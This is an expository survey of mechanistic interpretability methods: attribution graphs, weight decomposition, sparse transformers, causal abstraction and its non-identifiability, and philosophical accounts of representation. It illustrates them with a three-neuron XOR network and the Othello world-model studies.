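Attribution graphs use smaller units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the current version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder reproduces activations, whereas a transcoder imitates an MLP, turning the MLP's input into its output through a few active features. Researchers can then follow the computation from feature to feature without passing through the original neurons.

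Ameisen and colleagues let each feature read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Otherwise, a property that persists through ten layers might appear as ten separate features, one in each layer. They trained up to 30 million such features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

A replacement model uses the features in place of the MLPs. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers excluded easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, they add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, and they fix the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from the original run. This gives a local replacement model, whose output on this prompt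 matches the original's exactly.

The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. The error terms are also specific to a single prompt, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the local model behaves like the original only on that prompt.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

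influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's total input is the sum of these influences. In an example with invented numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.5 from an error term, for a total of 4.5.

An attribution graph shows all such influences for one prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that contribute most to the output. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram.

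### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use both routes together.

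The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated those for another place, taken from a different prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento" for California, "Atlanta" for Georgia and "Constantinople" for the Byzantine Empire. This is strong evidence that a state or country is an intermediate step, because a purely memorised link between Dallas and Austin would have no such step to swap. It is weaker evidence about how much the two-step route contributes without intervention.

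*ADAG* (2026) reports the same route from city to state to capital in Llama 3.1 8B, using MLP neurons as the units. Its pipeline also automates the last step, grouping the neurons and describing each group. Finding the route in a second model with different units makes it less likely that the route is an artifact of transcoders. Anthropic released tools for tracing open-weight models in May 2025, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

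### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own impression of usefulness, not a measured rate of correct explanations. The published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these show only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Fixing the attention weights is the most serious limitation of attribution graphs. A graph can show what information an attention head moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after seeing the acronym's first letter. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it matters mainly by guiding attention, which the graph doesn't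 record. The S-inhibition heads in the name circuit work this way, so an attribution graph would miss the central step of that mechanism.

Error terms have no incoming connections, so the explanation stops wherever an important path runs through one. The graphs also contain only active features. If a model gives an answer because something switched off a feature that would have prevented it, that feature doesn't appear. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of interventions were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

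### Taking the weights apart

Transcoders describe activations with functions that the network itself doesn't contain. Another approach takes apart the network's own weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested one such method on toy models, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a small language model.

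A layer's weights form a matrix W, which the method splits into simple parts:

W ≈ u_1·v_1ᵀ + u_2·v_2ᵀ + … + u_n·v_nᵀ

Each part measures how far the input extends along v and writes that multiple of u. In the three-neuron network, the weights into h1, h2 and h3 split into two such parts. One computes x + y and writes it to both h1 and h2, and the other copies x to h3. We could delete the second part without changing any output. The first part corresponds to a step of the algorithm, adding the inputs, even though it spans two neurons.

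Training splits the original weights into parts that add up to them, with as few parts as possible needed on any one input. It must also be possible to remove the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. This rules out misleading cases where two parts cancel, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one does. Testing every combination is infeasible, so an optimiser searches for the most damaging ones during training.

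The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The method found 9,972 active parts, and the model needed about 205 of them for each token. The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same prediction error as the parts.

| What the researchers ran | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
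|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

The parts needed on a given token therefore leave out much of what the model learned. Deliberate attacks, which search for the most damaging removals, do more harm. After 20 search steps, the decomposed model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure where 0 means identical, and after 160 steps by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks isn't desirable, but they haven't settled how robust a good decomposition should be.

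In its standard form, the method needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same accuracy. That comparison favours the method because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train layer by layer. When both were trained on the same goal, the method no longer had a clear advantage, although transcoders did worse when tested on a goal they hadn't been trained on.

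Weight decomposition also covers attention, including the computation of where to attend, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. The parts it found in attention layers typically spanned several heads. If this is true of other models, a single head may be the wrong unit for describing circuits like the one in GPT-2 small. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends the approach by treating each part as a combination of what it reads, what it writes, and the context in which it is active.

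### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled instead of untangling an ordinary one. OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They forced most weights to be exactly zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part the model could do without. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

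One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit, one neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. This circuit comes close to a mechanism in the philosophers' sense because we can state what each part does, and the connections show how these operations fit together. It also shows why the head attends where it does, which attribution graphs omit.

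These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A clear circuit in a sparse model also does not show that an ordinary model does the task in the same way. As an early answer, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations, so that changing an interpretable part of the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the ordinary one.

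## When an algorithm is a true description of a network

Once researchers know what a network's parts do, they often describe its mechanism as a short procedure, such as "discard the repeated name" or "add the angles". The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza shows that people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about which procedure a network runs. To settle such disputes, we need to define what it means for a network to run an algorithm.

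An algorithm can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them, because many algorithms compute the same function. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. On this view, an algorithm explains a network's behaviour only if it also correctly predicts what would happen if something inside the network were different. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory of interpretability on this requirement, extending earlier work on when one causal model simplifies another.

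### Intervening and translating in either order

Causal abstraction compares a network with a high-level model, which consists of a few variables and a rule for computing each one. Here is a candidate for the three-neuron network, which we can call account A:

OR = 1 if at least one input is on, otherwise 0

AND = 1 if both inputs are on, otherwise 0

output = OR − AND

We also need a map, τ, that translates states of the network into values of these variables. If we ignore the idle neuron h3, a state is a pair (h1, h2), and account A uses

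OR = h1 − h2, AND = h2

When both inputs are on, for example, the state is (2, 1), so OR and AND are both 1.

Another map, ω, translates interventions. To switch AND on without changing OR, we have to raise h2 from 0 to 1 and raise h1 by 1 as well, because otherwise h1 − h2 would change. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(network after i) = high-level model after ω(i)

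In other words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening on the high-level model.

For the input (1, 0), the state is also (1, 0), so OR is 1 and AND is 0. If we set AND to 1 in the high-level model, the output becomes 1 − 1 = 0. The matching intervention puts the network in state (2, 1), where its output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. The outputs agree here and would agree for any other state, because OR − AND = (h1 − h2) − h2 = h1 − 2·h2, which is the network's output formula.

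Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to turn a network into such a model: dropping some parts (here h3), grouping others, and merging values whose differences don't matter. They illustrate merging with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

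Causal abstraction can reject an algorithm even if all its outputs are correct. Account B computes SUM = x + y, then AND = max(0, SUM − 1), and outputs SUM − 2·AND. Suppose SUM corresponds to h1 and AND to h2. Under account B, changing SUM from 1 to 2 on the input (1, 0) should change AND from 0 to 1 and the output from 1 to 0. But in the network, setting h1 to 2 leaves h2 at 0, because h2 depends on the inputs and not on h1, so the output is 2.

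Account B passes the test if we instead identify SUM with the total x + y that enters both neurons, because changing that total changes both of them. The test therefore applies to an algorithm together with a proposed location for each of its variables.

### Interchange interventions

In a large network, researchers can't check the condition by algebra, so they usually test it with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input but patch in one variable's value from a run on a source input. They then do the same in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs on which the outputs agree. If the base and source are always the same input, it measures how accurately the algorithm predicts the network's ordinary output.

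The three-neuron network has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs for each variable, and account A is correct on all of them. If we keep its algorithm but change only h2 when we swap AND, the accuracy falls to 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. With base (1, 0) and source (1, 1), for instance, the algorithm gives 0 but the network gives 1 − 2 = −1.

The score also depends on how we compare outputs. If we record only whether the output is above 0.5, the misplaced version gets all 16 pairs right, because −1 and 0 both count as "no". Studies of language models often compare only the most likely answer, so they can miss this kind of error.

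Researchers must also find where each variable is, and it may be spread over thousands of neurons. Distributed alignment search, a method from 2023, learns the location. In its simplest form, it looks for a direction d of length 1 and swaps only the part of the activation along d:

h_new = h_base + (d · h_source − d · h_base)·d

The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts d, or a set of directions at right angles to each other, so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs they did not use in training.

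In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used this method on a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, only the total remained. In between, no partial sum completely fitted the model's computation, but X + Y fitted better than the other pairs, probably because the model can use the earlier X but not the later Z when it processes Y.

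The hypothesis that the model computes X + Y + Z in a single step scored perfectly at every layer because it has almost no content. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure a hypothesis by its strength as well as its accuracy, where strength is the number of inputs for which it specifies intermediate steps. They let different inputs follow different algorithms, which gave stronger hypotheses at every level of accuracy, but there was still a trade-off between strength and accuracy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, so an explanation with too much content can also score perfectly.

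### Two accounts that both pass

Account C has the same variables as account B, but computes AND directly from the inputs, as the network does. The table compares accounts A and C when we switch AND on for the input (1, 0).

| | Account A | Account C |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | OR = h1 − h2, AND = h2 | SUM = h1, AND = h2 |
| Rule for the output | OR − AND | SUM − 2·AND |
| Values before the change | OR = 1, AND = 0 | SUM = 1, AND = 0 |
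| State after switching AND on | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output by the account's rule | 0 | −1 |
| Output of the network in that state | 0 | −1 |

Each account passes its own tests perfectly. The method for reading AND from the network is the same in both, so no probe could help us choose between them. They differ in which change of state counts as switching AND on. In account A, OR has to stay the same, so h1 must rise along with h2, whereas in account C, h1 has to stay the same. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that we cannot tell from exact agreement under interventions where a network represents each high-level variable.

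There are infinitely many accounts like these. For any number k, we can define a variable R = h1 − k·h2 and use the rule

output = R − (2 − k)·AND

This is account C when k is 0 and account A when k is 1. When k is 2, R is the answer and AND has no effect on it. So how much AND affects the output depends on what else we hold fixed.

As in statistics, an explanation is identifiable if the available evidence could rule out all others, except those that differ from it only in ways we have declared irrelevant. Neither A nor C is identifiable from interventions on h1 and h2, unless we declare the difference between them irrelevant.

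### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search for explanations by brute force. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or (XOR).

They first ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that computed exclusive or perfectly. Then they tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. In our three-neuron network, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. Only the OR reading works there, because two AND gates can't produce exclusive or. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

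They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one placement. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

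The 45,543 readings are weaker evidence than the 159 placements, because a circuit only had to give the right outputs and could include parts it didn't need. The placements also had to pass intervention tests. Some placements may still be harmless duplicates, since a network can hold the same value in several places. But two different algorithms passed, so the tests did not even determine which algorithm the network runs.

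### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. Distributed alignment search looks for variables along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. If we allow maps of any complexity, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, provided that four further conditions hold:

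- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts.
- Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation must lead to each possible output.
- The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The proof works because a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. No two inputs share a state, so each state identifies its input, and the map can assign that state the values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map can put the network in any state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation itself, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

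Without h3, the three-neuron network doesn't meet these conditions, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same values of h1 and h2. No map from those two values can give a variable that depends on which input was on. With h3 included, all four inputs produce different states. This makes false accounts of the network's computation possible, even though h3 plays no part in that computation.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on the Pythia models, a family of open language models, using the task with John and Mary. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the person giving something was the first or the second of the two people named. With complex maps, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after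 about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map fitted almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps fitted well only as the model became good at the task.

The maps are more limited in practice than in the theorem. In a separate experiment with a small network, one of three algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy even with a complex map, possibly because the map was too small. More importantly, when the researchers trained a map on some names and tested it on others, accuracy was low. The map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general location for the variable. Testing on new sentences with the same names did not reveal this, so the test examples have to differ from the training examples in the relevant way, which here meant using new names.

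The result makes the earlier argument about powerful probes relevant again, because a powerful map can run an algorithm that the network doesn't. Intervening on the network does not by itself prevent this.

### Restricting the maps

Méloux and colleagues, in a revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, distinguish two reasons why several explanations may fit. In *underspecification*, the set of allowed explanations is too large to rule out all but one using the evidence, and they recommend restricting the set. In *overdetermination*, the network has redundant pathways, and they recommend asking richer questions about the network. Accounts A and C are a case of underspecification, because the network has only one pathway and the accounts divide it up differently.

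The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. It excludes lookup tables, but it doesn't guarantee a true account. Consider account D, another standard way to compute exclusive or:

ONLY-X = 1 if x is on and y is off, otherwise 0

ONLY-Y = 1 if y is on and x is off, otherwise 0

output = ONLY-X + ONLY-Y

If we include h3, we can read these variables as

ONLY-X = h3 − h2, ONLY-Y = h1 − h2 − h3

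Their sum is h1 − 2·h2, so this account passes every interchange test. The table shows which accounts survive different restrictions.

| Maps we allow | Account A | Account C | Account D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each variable is one neuron | No | Yes | No |
| Variables lie along directions at right angles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any reversible linear map | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is the usual restriction in distributed alignment search. It excludes account A but allows account D, which relies on a neuron that has no effect on the network's output. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping ONLY-X along its direction, (0, −1, 1), changes the state from (0, 0, 0) to (0, −0.5, 0.5). The output becomes 0 − 2·(−0.5) = 1, as account D requires. But this is a dormant pathway like the one in Makelov and colleagues' example. The difference between the base and the source along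 this direction comes from h3, and the swap changes the output only by pushing h2 to −0.5, a value that the neuron can never produce.

*Parasite Features* (2026) defines parasite features as those that imitate a hypothesised variable by linking causally unrelated parts of a network, and shows that linear maps can find them in trained networks. More flexible maps found more of them, including one that used the gender of a sentence's subject to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A network with such a feature may still represent the real variable in a non-linear way, which a restriction to linear maps could miss. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose how flexible the maps should be case by case, and should use linear maps if they have reason to think that the property is linear.

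We could instead restrict interventions to states that the network reaches without intervention. This favours account A, because swapping AND in all 16 pairs produces an unnatural state once under account A, for base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), and six times under account C. Requiring each variable to be one neuron favours account C. Both restrictions are reasonable, but they select different accounts, so a paper that adopts either should present it as an assumption.

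### Asking richer questions

Méloux and colleagues give an example of overdetermination in which richer questions work. Two neurons, p and q, each copy the same input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. Either neuron alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, as in the earlier example of an incomplete circuit. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because {p} and {q} are the same size. No other general preference would help either, because swapping p and q leaves the network unchanged.

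Intervening on one neuron at a time does distinguish the circuits. If we force p on while the input is off, the network's output turns on. The circuit {q} leaves out p, so it wrongly predicts that the output stays off. Forcing q on rules out {p} in the same way. Only the circuit containing both neurons predicts the output correctly under both interventions.

Adding questions can reduce, but never increase, the number of allowed explanations that answer every question correctly. The choice of questions also determines the claim. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that agreement under mild swaps and agreement under severe swaps are different claims, and a score for one doesn't certify the other.

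Further interventions on h1 and h2 can't separate accounts A and C, because both accounts give the right output for every pair of values, including pairs that no input produces. We would have to intervene somewhere else, for example on the weights. Suppose we disable h2 by changing its constant from −1 to −2. When both inputs are on, the state is now (2, 0). In account C, only AND is wrong, and SUM is still 2. In account A, both variables are wrong, because AND is 0 instead of 1 and OR is 2 instead of 1.

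This is a reason to prefer account C if we want to predict the effects of damage or further training. It doesn't refute account A, which still describes the damaged state correctly once we have translated it.

### Preferring simpler explanations

Scientists often use qualities such as simplicity to choose between theories that fit the same data. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this approach to interpretability. It begins with a case in which two teams studied the same model on the same task and published contradictory mechanisms that each looked valid.

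They distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The first measure is enough to reject account D, which uses three neurons where two would do. It doesn't distinguish A from C, because each has two variables and two neurons.

Neither account has a clearly shorter description once we count the map as well as the rule. Account A has the shorter rule, with no factor of 2, and its variables take only two values each, whereas SUM takes three. But account C has the shorter map, because each of its variables is a single neuron. We should count the map because Sutter and colleagues showed how much of an algorithm a map can contain.

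Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve

log(accuracy) − complexity

In the infinite family above, an account with k = 0.37 fits as well as A or C, but its map and its rule both need awkward numbers. The whole-number accounts are therefore better by this criterion, but it can't be used to decide between A and C.

Another of their criteria is fruitfulness, or success on data that nobody had when they formed the explanation. If we give the network the new input x = 2, y = 1, its neurons have the values h1 = 3 and h2 = 2, so the output is −1. If we compute OR, SUM and AND by their original definitions, account A gives 1 − 1 = 0 and account C gives 3 − 2 = 1, and both are wrong. We can repair both by replacing AND with "the excess of the total over 1", which is 2 here. Account A then gives 1 − 2 = −1 and account C gives 3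 − 4 = −1. We therefore learn something about h2 from the new input, but not which account to prefer.

These criteria help rule out bad explanations, but they won't always leave just one. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuits in their enumeration did not single out one explanation. They also question whether one extra node is reason enough to reject an entirely different account.

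### One true algorithm or several

If several explanations remain, researchers can report all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this, by analogy with a confidence interval. For the three-neuron network, they would report that h2 registers the excess over 1, that the output is h1 − 2·h2, and that the evidence does not determine k. This is more informative than a list of explanations because it separates what they share from what is a matter of choice. In large networks, nobody can list every explanation that fits, but researchers can still look for alternatives to the one they prefer and publish those that the evidence does not rule out.

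Realists about algorithms think that a trained network runs a particular algorithm, whether or not researchers find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network's learned internal structure contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour. In their view, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs alone is not enough.

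This standard is demanding, but applying it to our example raises the earlier question again. The variables of account C match the activations of h1 and h2 directly, but those of account A match only after we subtract one activation from the other. Whether A is faithful depends on whether we allow such a translation, and we can't determine that from the activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on the person who wants it. People bring their own concepts, and they need a different level of detail to steer a model roughly than to guarantee that it is safe. This is compatible with realism about the network's structure, because people can describe one structure at several levels of detail without contradicting each other.

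Pluralists go further and accept rival explanations at the same level. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to support prediction and control, having several may do no harm. Méloux and colleagues present pluralism as one possible response, alongside stricter criteria for researchers who think understanding requires a single explanation.

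The worked example supports a limited pluralism. Accounts A and C are translations of each other, since OR = SUM − AND, and a realist can regard them as one algorithm in two notations. But Account D relies on ONLY-X, which we can't compute from SUM and AND because they don't record which input was on. Account D therefore attributes to the network a distinction it doesn't use to produce its output, and both realists and pluralists have reason to reject it.

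Even a harmless choice of notation can matter in practice. Someone who tells an engineer to "switch AND on" for the input (1, 0) has to specify whether h1 should change too, because the output will be 0 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.

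## What makes an internal state mean something

The accounts in the last section had variables with names such as AND and SUM, and they applied regardless of what the inputs x and y were about. Most labels in interpretability are stronger claims. Calling a unit a dog detector means claiming that it represents dogs, and a representation can be incorrect.

Correlation alone doesn't give a state this kind of meaning. If you throw letter blocks into a pond, someone with good enough instruments could work out from the ripples which word they spelled. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses this example to show that information can be decodable even when nothing represents it.

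### Information, use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into a test. A set of activations represents a property if:

- the activations carry information about the property;
- the system uses this information to do its task;
- an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

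The first test is a successful probe. The second is an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property but leaves probes for other properties roughly as they were. The output should then get worse in the way we would expect from losing that information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its predictions might be worse, but it would still be using the information we meant to remove.

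The third test starts from a mistake by the model. In an invented example of Harding's, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we change the activation so that probes give a higher probability to the true label, "noun". We can measure their distance from the truth as −log₂ of that probability, so raising it from 10% to 80% reduces the distance from 3.3 bits to 0.3. If the explanation is right, BERT should now be more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

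No experiment can check every plausible probe or control for every other property, so Harding treats the tests as ideals that real experiments approach to different degrees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase the third condition more loosely, requiring only that a researcher can patch in information from another input and predictably make the model mistake the current input for one with the property. Such a patch shows that the state can cause errors, but not that it causes any of the errors the model makes without a patch.

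*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition. Harding includes it because representations should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentations why it fails. The paper replies that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a task, so neither representation nor misrepresentation explains the outcome by itself. It also objects that tying representation to one task makes the resulting claims less general. The first objection is fair as a point about explaining success, but we still need a way to tell when a state is wrong. Without one, we can't distinguish a faulty dog detector from a good detector of something else.

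The three-neuron network shows how much a neuron's meaning depends on its use. Suppose x and y come from two smoke detectors in the same room, and the output turns on a fault light when they disagree. Steam from a shower sets off both detectors, so h2 is 1 although there is no smoke. If h2 means "there is smoke", it is wrong. But the network uses h2 only to keep the fault light off when both detectors are on, and its value is correct for that purpose. This use favours the narrower meaning, "both detectors are on". The idle neuron h3 carries information about the first detector, but it fails the second condition, so it represents nothing.

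### Three accounts of where meaning comes from

Harding's conditions draw on several older theories. Informational theories start from the way smoke carries information about fire. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske used "information" in a strict sense, in which nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one. If meaning were only information in this sense, no state could be wrong. Informational theories therefore need a looser notion of information, or a rule that lets a state represent that there is a fire without carrying the information that there is one.

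Selected-function accounts, of which Ruth Millikan's is the best known, explain a state's meaning by its history. A heart is for pumping blood because hearts persisted by pumping it. Similarly, a state means whatever it had to correspond to for the parts of the system that use it to do their job. In a neural network, training takes the place of natural selection. The third kind of account explains a state's meaning by its role in the system, that is, by what it leads the system to infer and do.

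The accounts disagree on a hard case. Suppose a network sorts photographs into dogs and everything else, and one of its units is active on every dog and every fox. The unit might mean "dog" and misrepresent foxes as dogs, or it might mean something broader than "dog". In a test on 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show dogs and 20 show foxes, "dog" would match the unit's activity on 980 photographs, and "dog or fox" would match it on all 1,000.

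| Account | What fixes the meaning | Verdict on the foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the unit goes along with in these photographs | No error: it means "dog or fox" |
| Selected function | What made the unit useful in training | Error if the training data had foxes labelled "not dog"; otherwise unclear |
| Role | What later parts do when the unit is active | Depends on what they do |

Using correlation to decide what a unit means always favours the broader meaning. The description "whatever makes this unit active" fits every unit perfectly, so on this account no unit would ever be in error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

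A network's training history helps determine whether a unit means "dog" or "dog or fox" only if the training data contained foxes. Without foxes, training would have preserved either kind of unit equally well. Harding accepts that when two properties occur together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

Under the role account, researchers can test whether the unit misrepresents foxes by switching it off on the fox photographs. If the network stops calling foxes dogs and nothing else gets worse, the unit was misrepresenting them. If the network also has to name foxes and gets worse at it, it was relying on the unit for foxes too, so the broader meaning is better. The result still depends on the task. For a wildlife camera meant to find any member of the dog family, responding to foxes is not a mistake. Harding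 therefore has researchers state the task in advance. This also avoids the question of whether the unit is about animals or only about patterns in photographs.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) notes that explaining a state's meaning by the information it carries works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Explaining meaning by the state's role works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several meanings possible, so many philosophers now combine the two approaches.

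### The Othello network

The best-studied real case is a network that plays Othello, a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Players place discs to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of moves such as "C5", with no board or rules, and its task was to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

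They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes always got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% to 29% they got wrong on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes got the error down to 1.7%. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a non-linear probe might be computing the board state rather than reading it from the network. But the same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on the random network, which is evidence that the low error was mostly due to the network's training.

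To test whether the network uses what the probe decodes, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or extra move as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board with the adjustment and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

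In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" or "white". Changing only the labels raised the best accuracy of a linear probe from 75.0% to 99.6%.

The reason is the function that the three-neuron network computes.

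| Player to move | Disc is | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or not "mine" on White's turn. This is an exclusive or, so a linear probe for colour would fail even if the network represented both whose disc it is and whose turn it is linearly, while a non-linear probe could combine the two. The original non-linear probe may therefore have translated the network's board into colours, though it need not have reconstructed the board.

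Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board by adding a direction to the residual stream. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per board, about the same as the more complicated method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 with that method.

### Choosing between descriptions of the board

These edits don't decide between the two descriptions. When it is Black's turn, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing it from white to black, so both descriptions predict the same new moves. Other evidence favours "mine" and "yours". Later neurons can easily read the linear form, and some attention heads attend only to one player's moves, switching players at each turn.

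A more direct test would be to change only the network's internal signal for whose turn it is. Legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move and which belong to the opponent. If the network stores the board in those terms, its predictions should stay much the same. If it stores the discs' colours instead, it has to use the turn signal to work out the legal moves, so it should switch to predicting moves that are legal for the other player.

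A third description is that the network represents only as much of the board as it needs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined how models trained on Othello moves apply what they have learned to new tasks. When a model predicted the wrong board, that board often had the same legal next moves as the right one. The paper suggests that the models group boards by their legal next moves.

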